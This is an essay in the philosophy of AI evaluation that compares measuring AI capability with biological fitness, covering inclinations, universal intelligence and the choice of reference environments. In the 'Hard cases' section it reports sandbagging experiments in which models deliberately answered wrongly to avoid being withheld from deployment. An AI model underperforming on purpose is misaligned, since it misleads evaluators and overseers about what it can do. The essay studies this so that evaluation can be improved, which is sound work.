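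Carrying is also more complicated than the illustration suggests. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit numbers and lower accuracies on four- and six-digit numbers. But among problems of equal length, a longer chain of carries did not always lower accuracy, so counting carries doesn't fully rank problems by difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues expect early guesses to be partly wrong. The makers of the first thermometers, for example, had a mistaken theory of heat but stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to correct them.

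### Inclinations

For an inclination, π describes incentives instead of difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues consider whether a system will give advice that its rules forbid. An evaluator could vary how well the user justifies the request morally, how urgent it seems, and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. None of these affects whether the system can write the advice. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute take a similar approach in *Propensity Inference*, measuring how 12 features of the environment affect unsanctioned behaviour.

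Capabilities and inclinations can also have differently shaped functions. In the usual statistical models, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but an inclination can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a moderately cautious system makes the best choice. To represent this, they multiply a curve that rises with the strength of the inclination by one that falls:

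P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's inclination, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, the inclination can never be too strong, and the formula becomes the usual one for a capability.

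Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used written instructions to push twelve language models towards or away from inclinations such as taking risks or answering questions beyond their knowledge, and most of the models shifted as instructed. The team also tested whether ratings of the inclinations a task calls for improve predictions of success that already use ratings of its difficulty. The improvement was small. A standard score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction rose by 0.019 on average on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, and by 0.0015 on familiar ones, an increase that could easily be chance. Inclinations probably matter more when a system has a reason to fail.

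### Ability and trying

Philosophers have another way to separate ability from inclination. On the conditional analysis, which goes back to G.E. Moore in the early twentieth century, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Philosophers have adapted this to language models: a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do X. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, which doesn't assume that the model has intentions.

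The condition is meant to exclude luck and imitation. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "42" to everything, then asks for the sum of 19 and 23. The reply is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add, because the model would still reply "42" if we changed 23 to 24. A model that is adding should change its answer when the sum changes and keep it when only the wording changes. Changing the numbers also exposes a model that has memorized a benchmark's answers, since it will do badly on new problems.

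A model can count as trying under this test even when it fails. Many of the wrong answers that Bie and colleagues collected differ from the correct sum by only a few digits out of dozens, and are hard to explain except as failed attempts at addition.

The conditional analysis gives a yes-or-no answer once we decide how reliable a model has to be. The function p(v | π, θ) gives a graded answer, but it doesn't distinguish failed attempts from cases where the model was doing something else. Calculating the function from attempts alone seems a natural way to combine the two, but a model that attempts only the problems it finds easy would then look more capable than it is.

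An old objection to the conditional analysis is that people can't always try. Someone terrified of snakes might easily pick one up if they tried, but be unable to bring themselves to try. A language model could be in a similar position if its developers trained it so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt racist abuse. It might write fluent abuse if it tried, so the conditional analysis seems to imply that it still has the ability. This answer is often useful for today's models, because a little further training can undo their refusals, though strictly the retrained model is a different system.

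### Hard cases

Both accounts have trouble with a model that withholds effort, which evaluators call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a right answer might provide dangerous information, and it missed questions that it otherwise answered correctly. In the other, they told a model that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half its answers right. It did worse than without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

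Changing the incentives was enough to show that the models in these experiments still had the capability. Voudouris and colleagues' account can cover such cases if π includes both difficulty and incentives. The capability is then how success varies with difficulty when the incentives favour effort. But a model that underperforms under every incentive we try will look the same as one that lacks the capability.

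The conditional analysis excludes answers that the model wasn't trying to get right, but the simple test for trying can give the wrong result. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then reports a number that is one too high. Its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes, so it passes as an honest attempt, and we would conclude that the model can't add. The full definition avoids this mistake if we think of the best explanation, which is that the model is adding the numbers and then adding one. Looking inside the model may help. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers a mechanistic account of sandbagging that auditors could use to bring out withheld capabilities.

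Another difficulty arises when a model succeeds only with a certain prompt. Suppose it solves a type of logic puzzle only when told to list the possibilities first. The conditional analysis counts it as able to solve such puzzles, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. This seems right if the prompt just gets the model to use a method it already has. But if the prompt explains the method in detail, some of the credit should go to the person who wrote it, and if the prompt contains the answer, the model is only copying.

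In p(v | π, θ), we can treat the prompt as part of the context, and then the probability of success is high with one wording and low with others. Or we can treat it as part of the system, and then we are measuring the model and prompt together. Either works if we use it consistently. Such cases are ordinary in biology. Some pines release most of their seeds only after a fire, so they are fit where fires are common and less fit elsewhere. How much a rare prompt should count towards general competence depends on how we weight different environments.

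Tools make it even harder to say which system has the disposition. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it added even long numbers accurately, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. The model alone is bad at long addition, but that doesn't conflict with this result, because the model with its tool is a different system.

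Voudouris and colleagues make the same point about a fragile glass in a protective box. The box makes the glass less likely to break, but no less fragile. They think there is no universally correct choice of which system to test, but evaluators should state which one they have chosen. A safety evaluator may need to test a model without its protective filters, because the filters can fail, just as a hard enough shake can break the glass inside the box.

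People can be part of the system too. In some tests, a group of people uses an AI system to attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer. The result depends on the group's size, skill and motivation, so it may be a better measure of the people than of the AI.

One convention is to count whatever stays the same across all tests as part of the system. This is practical, but it makes the system's boundary depend on testers' habits. Biology has a similar problem with colonies of termites that live with fungi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these colonies as a case where reproductive success does not track evolutionary change. Some of the colony's adaptations are not fully biological. An AI agent with memory files, tools and helper agents is also a composite, but we can remove its parts and retest it.

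### Propensities, probabilities and frequencies

Even if capabilities are dispositions with probabilistic outcomes, some philosophers would hesitate to call them propensities, because the word has a narrower use in theories of probability. Popper proposed in 1959 that statements about probability describe the propensities of physical set-ups. On this view, a coin's 0.5 probability of landing heads is a tendency of that strength in the coin and the way someone tosses it. Isabelle Drouet and Francesca Merlin argued in 2015 that fitness is not a propensity in this sense, and that biologists' explanations in terms of fitness don't depend on this theory of probability.

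One simple reason to agree that fitness is different is that a probability can't be greater than 1, but the bird in the valley had a fitness of 1.7. An agent's expected score in bits can also be greater than 1. If Drouet and Merlin are right, we can still call fitness or competence a propensity in the looser sense of a probabilistic disposition, and the explanations work as well as before.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a deeper problem for Popper's theory in 1985. We can calculate the probability of an earlier condition given a later outcome, but that probability can't be a propensity. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, and it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If it succeeded at a task, the probability that the task was hard is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The 30% may well reflect a propensity of the agent. The 25% is an equally good probability, but it isn't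 a propensity, because succeeding at a task has no tendency to make the task hard.

Some philosophers of probability respond by separating propensities, probabilities and frequencies. In a coin toss, the propensity is a property of the coin and the set-up. It gives rise to a probability of heads on each toss, and the recorded frequencies are evidence about that probability. For fitness, the three are the properties that help an organism reproduce, the probability distribution over the number of offspring it might leave, and the number it actually leaves. An organism can then have different distributions in a wet valley and a dry one without itself changing.

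An AI agent's propensity would lie in its trained network and whatever else we count as part of the agent. The probabilities are the values of p(v | π, θ) in Bie and colleagues' formula, and the frequencies are the agent's test scores. Each value of p is therefore a number in a statistical model, not a propensity, and something in the language model's workings explains why it has that value.

This separation seems right but is not very informative by itself. If all we know about a propensity is that it produces certain probabilities, calling it a propensity doesn't explain them. We need evidence about the propensity that doesn't come from the agent's results.

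### Luck and the underlying traits

We need the same kind of evidence to recognize luck. For the 7 to 3 ratio, biologists could check each count of offspring only against earlier counts. Equal numbers would be more surprising in larger populations. If each birth independently has a 0.7 probability of coming from the first population, ten births will split evenly about 10% of the time, but a thousand births almost never will.

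Large counts can therefore rule out some kinds of luck, which makes the regress less damaging than it first appears. But they can't rule out an unusual year, because a harsh winter might affect all thousand births at once. The earlier counts might come from unusual years too. Counting births in more years would show how much the years differ, but not why they differ or which year better predicts the next.

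Evaluators of AI agents are in a better position. Suppose one agent solves 700 tasks and another solves 300, but a month later, on new tasks, they solve 500 each. If the evaluators have kept the agents and the tasks, they can rerun both tests. If both results repeat, the difference between them came from the tasks. This rules out one kind of luck, but we still don't know which month's tasks are a better guide to general competence.

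The encyclopedia's solution for biology is to define fitness as "ecological fitness", or how fully an organism's traits solve Dennett's design problems. The propensity to leave offspring is then a fallible measure of fitness, not its definition. To apply the same solution to AI agents, we would have to describe both the tasks and the agents without relying on success counts.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for rating a task's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 test questions. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that the system will fail, and explain the failure by its low ability on the second scale. One of the 18 scales is volume, because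 ten easy sums in one question give more chances to slip than a single sum does. Long additions with many close carries are hard in a similar way.

Ratings of this kind predicted success on new tasks and benchmarks better than the rival methods Zhou and colleagues tried. This makes the idea of design problems look more usable, at least for language models answering test questions. But Zhou and colleagues estimate each system's abilities from its successes at different levels of demand, so only their description of the tasks is independent of success counts.

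The finding about blocks of three digits is closer to the case of the moths. We can find out how a language model divides up numbers without asking it to add anything. For Claude Opus 4.1, Bie and colleagues worked this out from the block counts that Anthropic's software reports for numbers of different lengths. In all three models that use blocks of three digits, the rate of misalignment errors rose and fell in a three-digit cycle as the numbers got longer. The models that seem to read digits one at a time showed no such cycle. This connects a trait of the model to a feature of the task, much as the birds' eyesight connects dark wings to dark bark. But it doesn't show which models are better overall, since those that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors in total.

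Researchers can also look inside the network. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict the first digit of its answer to a three-digit sum. Several types of probe did this well, but the simplest failed. The probes are trained on the model's answers, so they still rely partly on its past behaviour. Predicting a model's answer is also different from knowing what makes it able to answer correctly.

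Evidence about mechanisms would be more useful. Bie and colleagues recount that Yaniv Nikankin and others studied addition, mostly in Llama models, and found several separate, flawed mechanisms that all push towards the right answer. If we knew which problems each mechanism handles, we could tell whether a good score came from a lucky choice of problems.

All of this concerns arithmetic, where we know exactly what the task requires. We seem to have no comparable account of agents that repair software or manage a company's purchasing. Claims about their general competence still depend mainly on how often they succeed in the environments where people have tried them.

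## Which environments fix an agent's competence

Suppose people have tried two agents at two kinds of work. Agent A completes 90% of its coding tasks but gets a good deal in only 30% of its negotiations. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time at both. To say which is more competent overall, we have to decide how much each kind of work counts. If coding has a share w of the total weight, A's overall success rate is

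0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

while B's is 0.6 for any w. So A ranks first only if coding has more than half of the weight. A scores 78% if coding has 80% of the weight, but 42% if it has 20%.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how we sort tasks into kinds. If coding and negotiation are the two kinds, the agents tie at 60%. But if an evaluator lists Python, Java and C programs as three kinds and negotiation as a fourth, coding has three quarters of the weight. If A is equally good in all three languages, it then leads by 75% to 60%.

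### The reference environment

Definitions of fitness have the same gap. Brandon, Mills and Beatty defined fitness relative to an environment E, but they still needed a principle for deciding which conditions belong to E. Marshall Abrams named this the problem of the reference environment. A bird's environment surely includes the hawks and winters of its valley. It is less clear whether it includes a flood that comes once in 500 years, or the next valley, which one bird in a thousand reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts defining fitness by design problems may have no satisfactory way to divide up the environment either.

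We have to decide which conditions the whole environment includes, how to divide it into smaller environments, and how much weight to give each one. The example of A and B keeps the whole environment fixed and varies only the weights. Adding a third kind of work, such as translating contracts, could change the ranking again.

In *The Unity of Fitness*, Abrams (2009) suggests treating an environment as a probability distribution over the conditions that members of a population might experience during a chosen interval. The flood is then part of the environment, but it has only about a 2% probability over ten years. The interval depends on what we want to explain. To explain why one type of bird became more common over a century, we would consider the conditions the birds might have experienced in that century.

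Abrams also thinks the relevant environment is that of the whole population, not of one organism. This gives the right answer about Scriven's twins, one of whom was killed by a falling tree. Both lived where trees sometimes fall, so surviving did not make the other twin fitter.

The same format works for AI agents, but it is harder to fill in. The birds in a valley can meet only what is in the valley or comes into it. An agent is software, and people can copy it into a bank, a video game and a hospital on the same afternoon. Its location doesn't limit the conditions it might meet, so someone has to choose the limits.

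### Competence condition by condition

One response is to give up on a single figure and state competence separately for each condition. Abrams has proposed this for fitness, and Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness: static or dynamic?*, discuss a version of his example. Some animals in a population find a rare food rich in carotenoids, the pigments that make carrots orange, and others never find it. Among animals that find the food, those with trait A survive to maturity more often than those with trait B. Among the rest, those with trait B survive more often:

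P(S_A | E) > P(S_B | E)

P(S_A | not E) < P(S_B | not E)

Here E is finding the food, and S_A and S_B are survival for animals with each trait. On Abrams's view, an animal doesn't become fitter when it finds the food, because it had both conditional fitnesses all along and the discovery only determines which one applies. Its fitness can therefore stay constant throughout its life even though its prospects change.

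For agents, this means saying that A's competence is 90% given a coding task and 30% given a negotiation, without combining these into an overall figure. Voudouris and colleagues' function p(v | π, θ) is a more detailed version of the same idea that uses measured features of the task instead of broad kinds of task.

Takacs and Bourrat object that conditional values can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether natural selection is happening at all. They imagine a habitat that is half rich in nutrients and half poor. Each animal ends up in one half by chance, regardless of its trait. The table gives the animals' average numbers of offspring.

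| | Trait A | Trait B |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient-rich half | 10 | 6 |
| Nutrient-poor half | 6 | 10 |
| Whole habitat | 8 | 8 |

A biologist who looks at each half of the habitat separately finds selection for A in one and for B in the other. A second biologist, who studies the same animals but treats nutrient levels as part of the background, finds two equally fit types and no selection. Takacs and Bourrat think that if selection is an objective process, whether it occurs in this population can't depend on how someone chooses to describe the habitat.

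The numbers are consistent, since 8 is the average of 10 and 6. A type can be fitter in one place, less fit in another and equally fit overall. The two descriptions conflict only if we insist on a single yes-or-no answer about selection. But the separate figures are more useful. If the whole habitat became rich in nutrients, the first biologist would predict that A would spread, and the second would have no reason to. We can also calculate the overall figures from the separate ones if we know how many animals live in each half, but we can't calculate the separate figures from the overall ones. This favours reporting an agent's success separately for each kind of task, even when we also want a total.

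It is harder to say where to stop dividing. In the nutrient-rich half, animals with trait A leave between 9 and 11 offspring. Some further condition, such as shade, may explain the difference, so we could divide that half again, and keep dividing. If we go on until every animal has an environment to itself, fitness no longer explains why one type does better than another. Abrams answers that only conditions that recur often enough to affect selection matter. The limit is vague, and within it biologists can divide the environment in whatever way suits their research. Takacs and Bourrat reply that whether selection occurs would then depend on researchers' interests.

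They link this to the reference class problem in probability theory. A sixty-year-old woman's chance of living to eighty depends on whether we class her with all sixty-year-old women, with smokers, or with smokers who swim every day. She belongs to all three classes, and it is hard to say which gives her real chance.

Agents raise the same difficulty, because we can divide coding by language, then by program, then by individual bug. If we divided it into single bugs, we would only have success rates on bugs we had already tried, and couldn't use them to predict success on the next one. Success rates for broader groups can help us predict success on new tasks if the tasks within each group are alike in the ways that affect success. We can therefore judge a division, regardless of anyone's interests, by how well success rates within its groups hold for new tasks. For some models, grouping long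 additions by their number of close carries did well on a test of this kind.

Even with a good division of environments, conditional competence often doesn't give an overall ranking of agents. A company that can pay for only one agent, and needs it for both coding and negotiation, still has to decide how much each matters.

### The tasks that agents actually get

The company could weight each kind of work by how often it comes up. If 70% of its tasks are coding, A will succeed at about 72% of all its tasks and B at 60%. These weights have a practical meaning, and Abrams suggests similar ones for biology.

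The mix of tasks can change, though. If coding falls to 40% of the work next year, A's success rate drops to 54% and A ranks below B, although neither agent has changed. Takacs and Bourrat describe a similar tension in biology, where the most consistent definition makes fitness a fixed property of an organism, but many of biologists' models let it vary with the organism's circumstances.

We can avoid the tension by specifying the mix. Relative to a mix of 70% coding and 30% negotiation, A's competence is 72%, and it stays at 72% after the company's work changes. But A then has no single competence in "the actual environment", because each period has its own mix. Other agents are also part of that mix, and some changes to it are irreversible.

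Another problem is that people choose which agent gets each task. Suppose agent C succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while agent D succeeds at 70% and 30%. C is better at both, so people send it the hard tasks. If nine in ten of C's tasks are hard and nine in ten of D's are easy, C succeeds 44% of the time and D 66%, so the better agent has a much worse record. If we give both the same mix, as Abrams's population-wide environment requires, C has the higher success rate. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, C succeeds 60% of the time and D 50%.

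We want to remove such differences only when they come from other people's choices or from luck. If a bird's own preferences lead it to the half of the valley with more food, those preferences seem to be part of what makes it fit. Similarly, an agent that picks its own tasks deserves some credit for picking ones it can do.

It can also be unclear what it means to give two agents the same environment. Walsh (2022), in *Environment as Abstraction*, argues that organisms adapt to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a setting presents to a particular kind of organism. These depend on the organism as well as its surroundings. For example, an insect can walk on the surface of a pond that a deer drinks from. Walsh concludes that the environment in evolutionary models is an abstraction and not a separate external cause. Likewise, two models given the same long addition problem can face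 different obstacles because they split up the digits differently.

### Equal weight for every problem

If we weight problems by actual use, our measure of competence depends on what people happen to want. Weighting every possible problem equally would avoid this, but Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods then perform equally well on average.

For example, if each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A search method opens two different boxes and succeeds if it finds at least one prize. Whichever box it opens first is empty in four of the eight arrangements, and whichever it opens next is also empty in two of those four. So every method fails in two arrangements and succeeds in six. Choosing the second box based on the contents of the first doesn't help, because when all arrangements count equally, the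 contents of one box carry no information about the others.

The result depends on the equal weights. If the third box usually holds a prize and the others usually don't, a method that opens the third box will do better than one that never does. The theorems therefore don't rule out that some agents are more competent than others in the actual world.

### All computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed unequal weights that they hoped would not depend on any culture or species. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. Their measure covers every environment whose probabilities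 a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all these environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most long, irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description.

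Legg and Hutter had two reasons for these weights. There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same positive weight, however small, would make the total infinite. They also wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, if a test question is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, we expect the answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, and then 58. Someone who answers 10 is assuming that the simpler rule is more likely.

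An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each time you say yes, he gives you the note. By the thirteenth you will surely say yes again, but this time he shoots you. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. The few environments where following a good pattern ends in disaster have little influence on an average over many environments.

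The score also separates general agents from narrow ones. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but can't do anything else, and chess has little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best of them, gets a higher score because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that those theorems assume all environments are weighted equally, which their measure doesn't do. This answers the objection, though they allow that another theorem might limit how well any computable agent could score.

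A more practical worry is that simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a recurring and similar criticism, that the weights depend on how simple a problem is to describe rather than how difficult it is. Legg and Hutter knew that these differ. A very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy, because doing nothing works as well as anything else. They chose complexity deliberately, since Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment and not to good ways of acting in it. This is still a problem for comparing agents like A and B, because if negotiation or software repair takes thousands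 of bits to describe, success at either has almost no effect on the score.

Nor can anyone calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly and develop an approximation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, but describes its incomputability as the main difficulty. A quantity we can only approximate can still be definite, as the length of a coastline at a given scale is. Having no single quantity to approximate would be a more serious problem.

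### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theory, the reference machine can be any of infinitely many universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run every possible program. The choice often matters little. If a 100-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, switching to the first machine raises the complexity of anything by at most 100 bits. When predicting a sequence, the switch adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence continues.

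A difference of a few bits in description length can change which agent has the higher weighted score. Suppose coding and negotiation were the only two environments. On one machine, coding has a ten-bit description and negotiation an eleven-bit one, so coding gets two thirds of the weight and agent A beats agent B by 70% to 60%. On another machine, coding takes twelve bits and negotiation ten, so coding gets a fifth of the weight and A loses by 42% to 60%.

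Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be as large as possible without some restriction on the machines. Their results concern AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does.

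Leike and Hutter make AIXI fail by changing the machine that the measure uses to weight environments. Suppose AIXI's first action would be to go left. In one environment, going left first ends all reward permanently, and any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. The new machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. With scores running from 0 to 1, AIXI gets at most 0.001, and any agent that starts by going right gets at least 0.999.

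Leike and Hutter can also leave the measure alone and change AIXI's own machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They weight this environment so heavily that AIXI considers it about 99.9% likely. AIXI then expects a reward of less than 0.001 from departing, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it. Even if the real environment is normal, AIXI never learns this, because the two environments are indistinguishable while it follows the policy.

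An AIXI built this way imitates whatever policy Leike and Hutter chose, so its score on the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses the same rigged weights, doing nothing gets almost the maximum score. They proved that every policy a computer can follow is nearly optimal for some choice of weights. The later thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that for AIXI, unlike for prediction, no theorem can guarantee that the choice of machine is harmless.

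These machines are contrived, and the results don't show that ordinary ones would rank agents absurdly. But to exclude the contrived machines, we need to say what makes a machine natural, and several attempts to do this have failed or only partly worked.

One idea is to use the simplest machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the one with the fewest internal states. This would narrow the choice, but having few states is no reason to think that a machine's short programs describe the environments that matter. Markus Müller tried to base the choice on how the machines simulate each other. He gave each machine a probability of simulating each other machine, depending on the length of the translator, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

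We could instead require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. The requirement also may not exclude the rigged machines. By their calculation, if ε is the reward below which AIXI would abandon its policy, the rigged machine needs at most about −log₂ ε extra bits to run any program from the ordinary one. For ε = 0.001, that is about ten bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but that description is very short if the policy is to do nothing.

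A symmetry requirement narrows the choice of measure further by excluding measures that reward agents for ignoring what happens, but it doesn't leave only one. Legg and Veness use weights under which an agent that acts at random scores halfway between the extremes. One way to get this is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, which has high and low rewards swapped. An agent that does nothing then gains in one exactly what it loses in the other, so it can't score near the top. But an environment and its mirror image may start with different rewards, so someone could still choose weights that favour agents that respond to those rewards in one particular way.

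More recently, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) has offered what it calls a partial answer. If a class of machines has properties that make it good for learning from evidence, that class can't allow arbitrary weights. Natural machines would have to meet this condition, but many different machines could meet it.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) takes these results as a sign of a wider problem. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so any claim about the performance of the program alone is subjective. This seems right, but we can deal with the problem by counting the interpreter as part of the agent, as we can with a model's tools. That makes the agent's behaviour definite, though it doesn't settle how to weight the environments.

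### Stated weights and dominance

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of measures, each of which is a sum of an agent's expected rewards across environments, with non-negative weights. Legg and Hutter's score is one member of the family, and the company's 70:30 mix is another if we limit the environments to two. Once we state the weights, an agent's score is as definite as the bird's fitness of 1.7 in its valley. But we can't say that A is more competent than B without specifying the weights.

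People can often agree on a ranking without agreeing on the weights. If one manager thinks coding is 60% of the company's work and another thinks it is 90%, they should both choose A. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of them put the share below 50% and the other put it above.

The weights don't matter when one agent dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Its total is at least as high under every set of weights, because each term in the sum is at least as large. For example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 60% of negotiations dominates agent B, although agent A doesn't dominate B.

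Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, there is a first situation where they take different actions. We can describe an environment that leads both agents to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever to whichever agent we prefer and nothing to the other. So for any two such agents, each does better than the other in some environment. Economists call an option Pareto optimal if nothing else is at least as good in every respect and better in one. By this standard every agent is optimal, including one that does nothing. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which weight environments equally, this result doesn't assume any weights.

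The construction uses environments that punish one particular action for no reason. We may be happy to leave those out, but then we are choosing the whole environment again. With dominance, we don't have to weight the environments, but we still have to decide which ones to include.

Whether one agent dominates another also depends on how finely we divide the kinds of task. Suppose the agent that dominates B scores 90% in coding because it solves 95% of tasks in common languages and 45% in old ones, which make up a tenth of the total. If B solves 60% of both, it is better at old languages, so listing the two kinds separately removes the dominance. The more kinds we distinguish, the more chances there are to find one where the weaker agent wins. Dominance across many narrow kinds of task is therefore much stronger evidence of greater competence than dominance across two broad ones. How often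 we should expect such dominance depends on whether agents that are good at one kind of task also tend to be good at the others.

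## Whether one general competence lies behind many successes

Agents that are good at coding may well tend to be good at negotiating too. That alone wouldn't show that a general competence makes them good at both, because we can average even unrelated scores. For example, we can average a person's height, savings and chess rating, but the result doesn't explain why the person is tall, rich or good at chess.

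Philosophers of biology disagree about fitness in much the same way. Causalists hold that differences in fitness cause populations to change. Statisticalists hold that fitness only summarizes how fast different types are growing in number, and that all the causes of change are births, deaths and other events in the lives of individual organisms.

### Whether fitness causes evolution

In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, Sober compared evolution to Newton's mechanics. Gravity and air resistance both act on a falling feather, and we can work out the effect of each and add the effects together. Sober suggested that selection, mutation, migration and chance act on populations in a similar way.

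Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, argue that this comparison fails. Gravity can act on a feather without air, but selection can't act without some form of inheritance, so we can't work out what selection would do by itself and then add the effect of inheritance.

Matthen and Ariew also distinguish two things biologists call fitness. An organism's vernacular fitness is its overall ability to compete, which comes from its traits. Predictive fitness, which appears in the equations of population genetics, is the expected growth rate of a gene or trait relative to others. They compare predictive fitness to the expected return on an investment. Profits can make an investment grow, but the expected return is only an estimate of that growth.

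Suppose you put $100 into a fund that grows by 6% a year and $100 into one that grows by 2%. The total grows by 4% in the first year and 4.04% in the second. After forty years the funds hold about $1,029 and $221, and the overall growth rate has risen to 5.3%. The faster fund now holds most of the money, much as a fitter type comes to make up most of a population. The difference in growth rates explains both changes, without a separate force of selection acting on the money.

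Matthen and Ariew treat chance in the same way. They reject the division of outcomes into those caused by selection and those caused by chance. We may be inclined to credit selection when an animal with poor eyesight falls off a cliff, and to blame chance when lightning kills a similar animal with better eyesight. Four tosses of a fair coin produce two heads more often than four, but the same coin and the same way of tossing it explain both results. No extra force acts only when the unlikely result comes up.

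In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) compare selection to purple dye spreading through a glass of water. Each molecule moves at random, with no tendency to go in any particular direction. But if we imagine a membrane across the glass, more molecules will hit it from the crowded side because more of them are there. The dye therefore spreads evenly, even though nothing pushes it outwards.

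They accept that some properties of large groups are causes, as when air pressure bursts a balloon. But the bursting is a separate event that the pressure causes, whereas a change in a population's make-up follows logically from who was born, who died and who moved.

Walsh and colleagues also accept ordinary causal explanations of particular cases. Birds ate more of the pale moths around Birmingham, which is enough to explain why dark moths spread there. The population models describe something more general that those moths share with the dark squirrels that spread in North America. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to interpret the fitness values in these models.

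Walsh and colleagues also argue that these values depend on which model a biologist chooses. In their example, a population starts with ten organisms of type H and ten of type T. Each H leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cool years, while each T leaves four in warm years and six in cool years. After eight years, six of them warm, H outnumbers T by about five to one. If we model only those eight years, H is fitter. If we model a climate in which warm and cool years are equally common, both types have the same average number of offspring, and H was lucky with the weather. They conclude that selection occurs only relative to a model. But as with the habitat that was half rich in nutrients, the two descriptions are compatible if we state the conditions each one covers.

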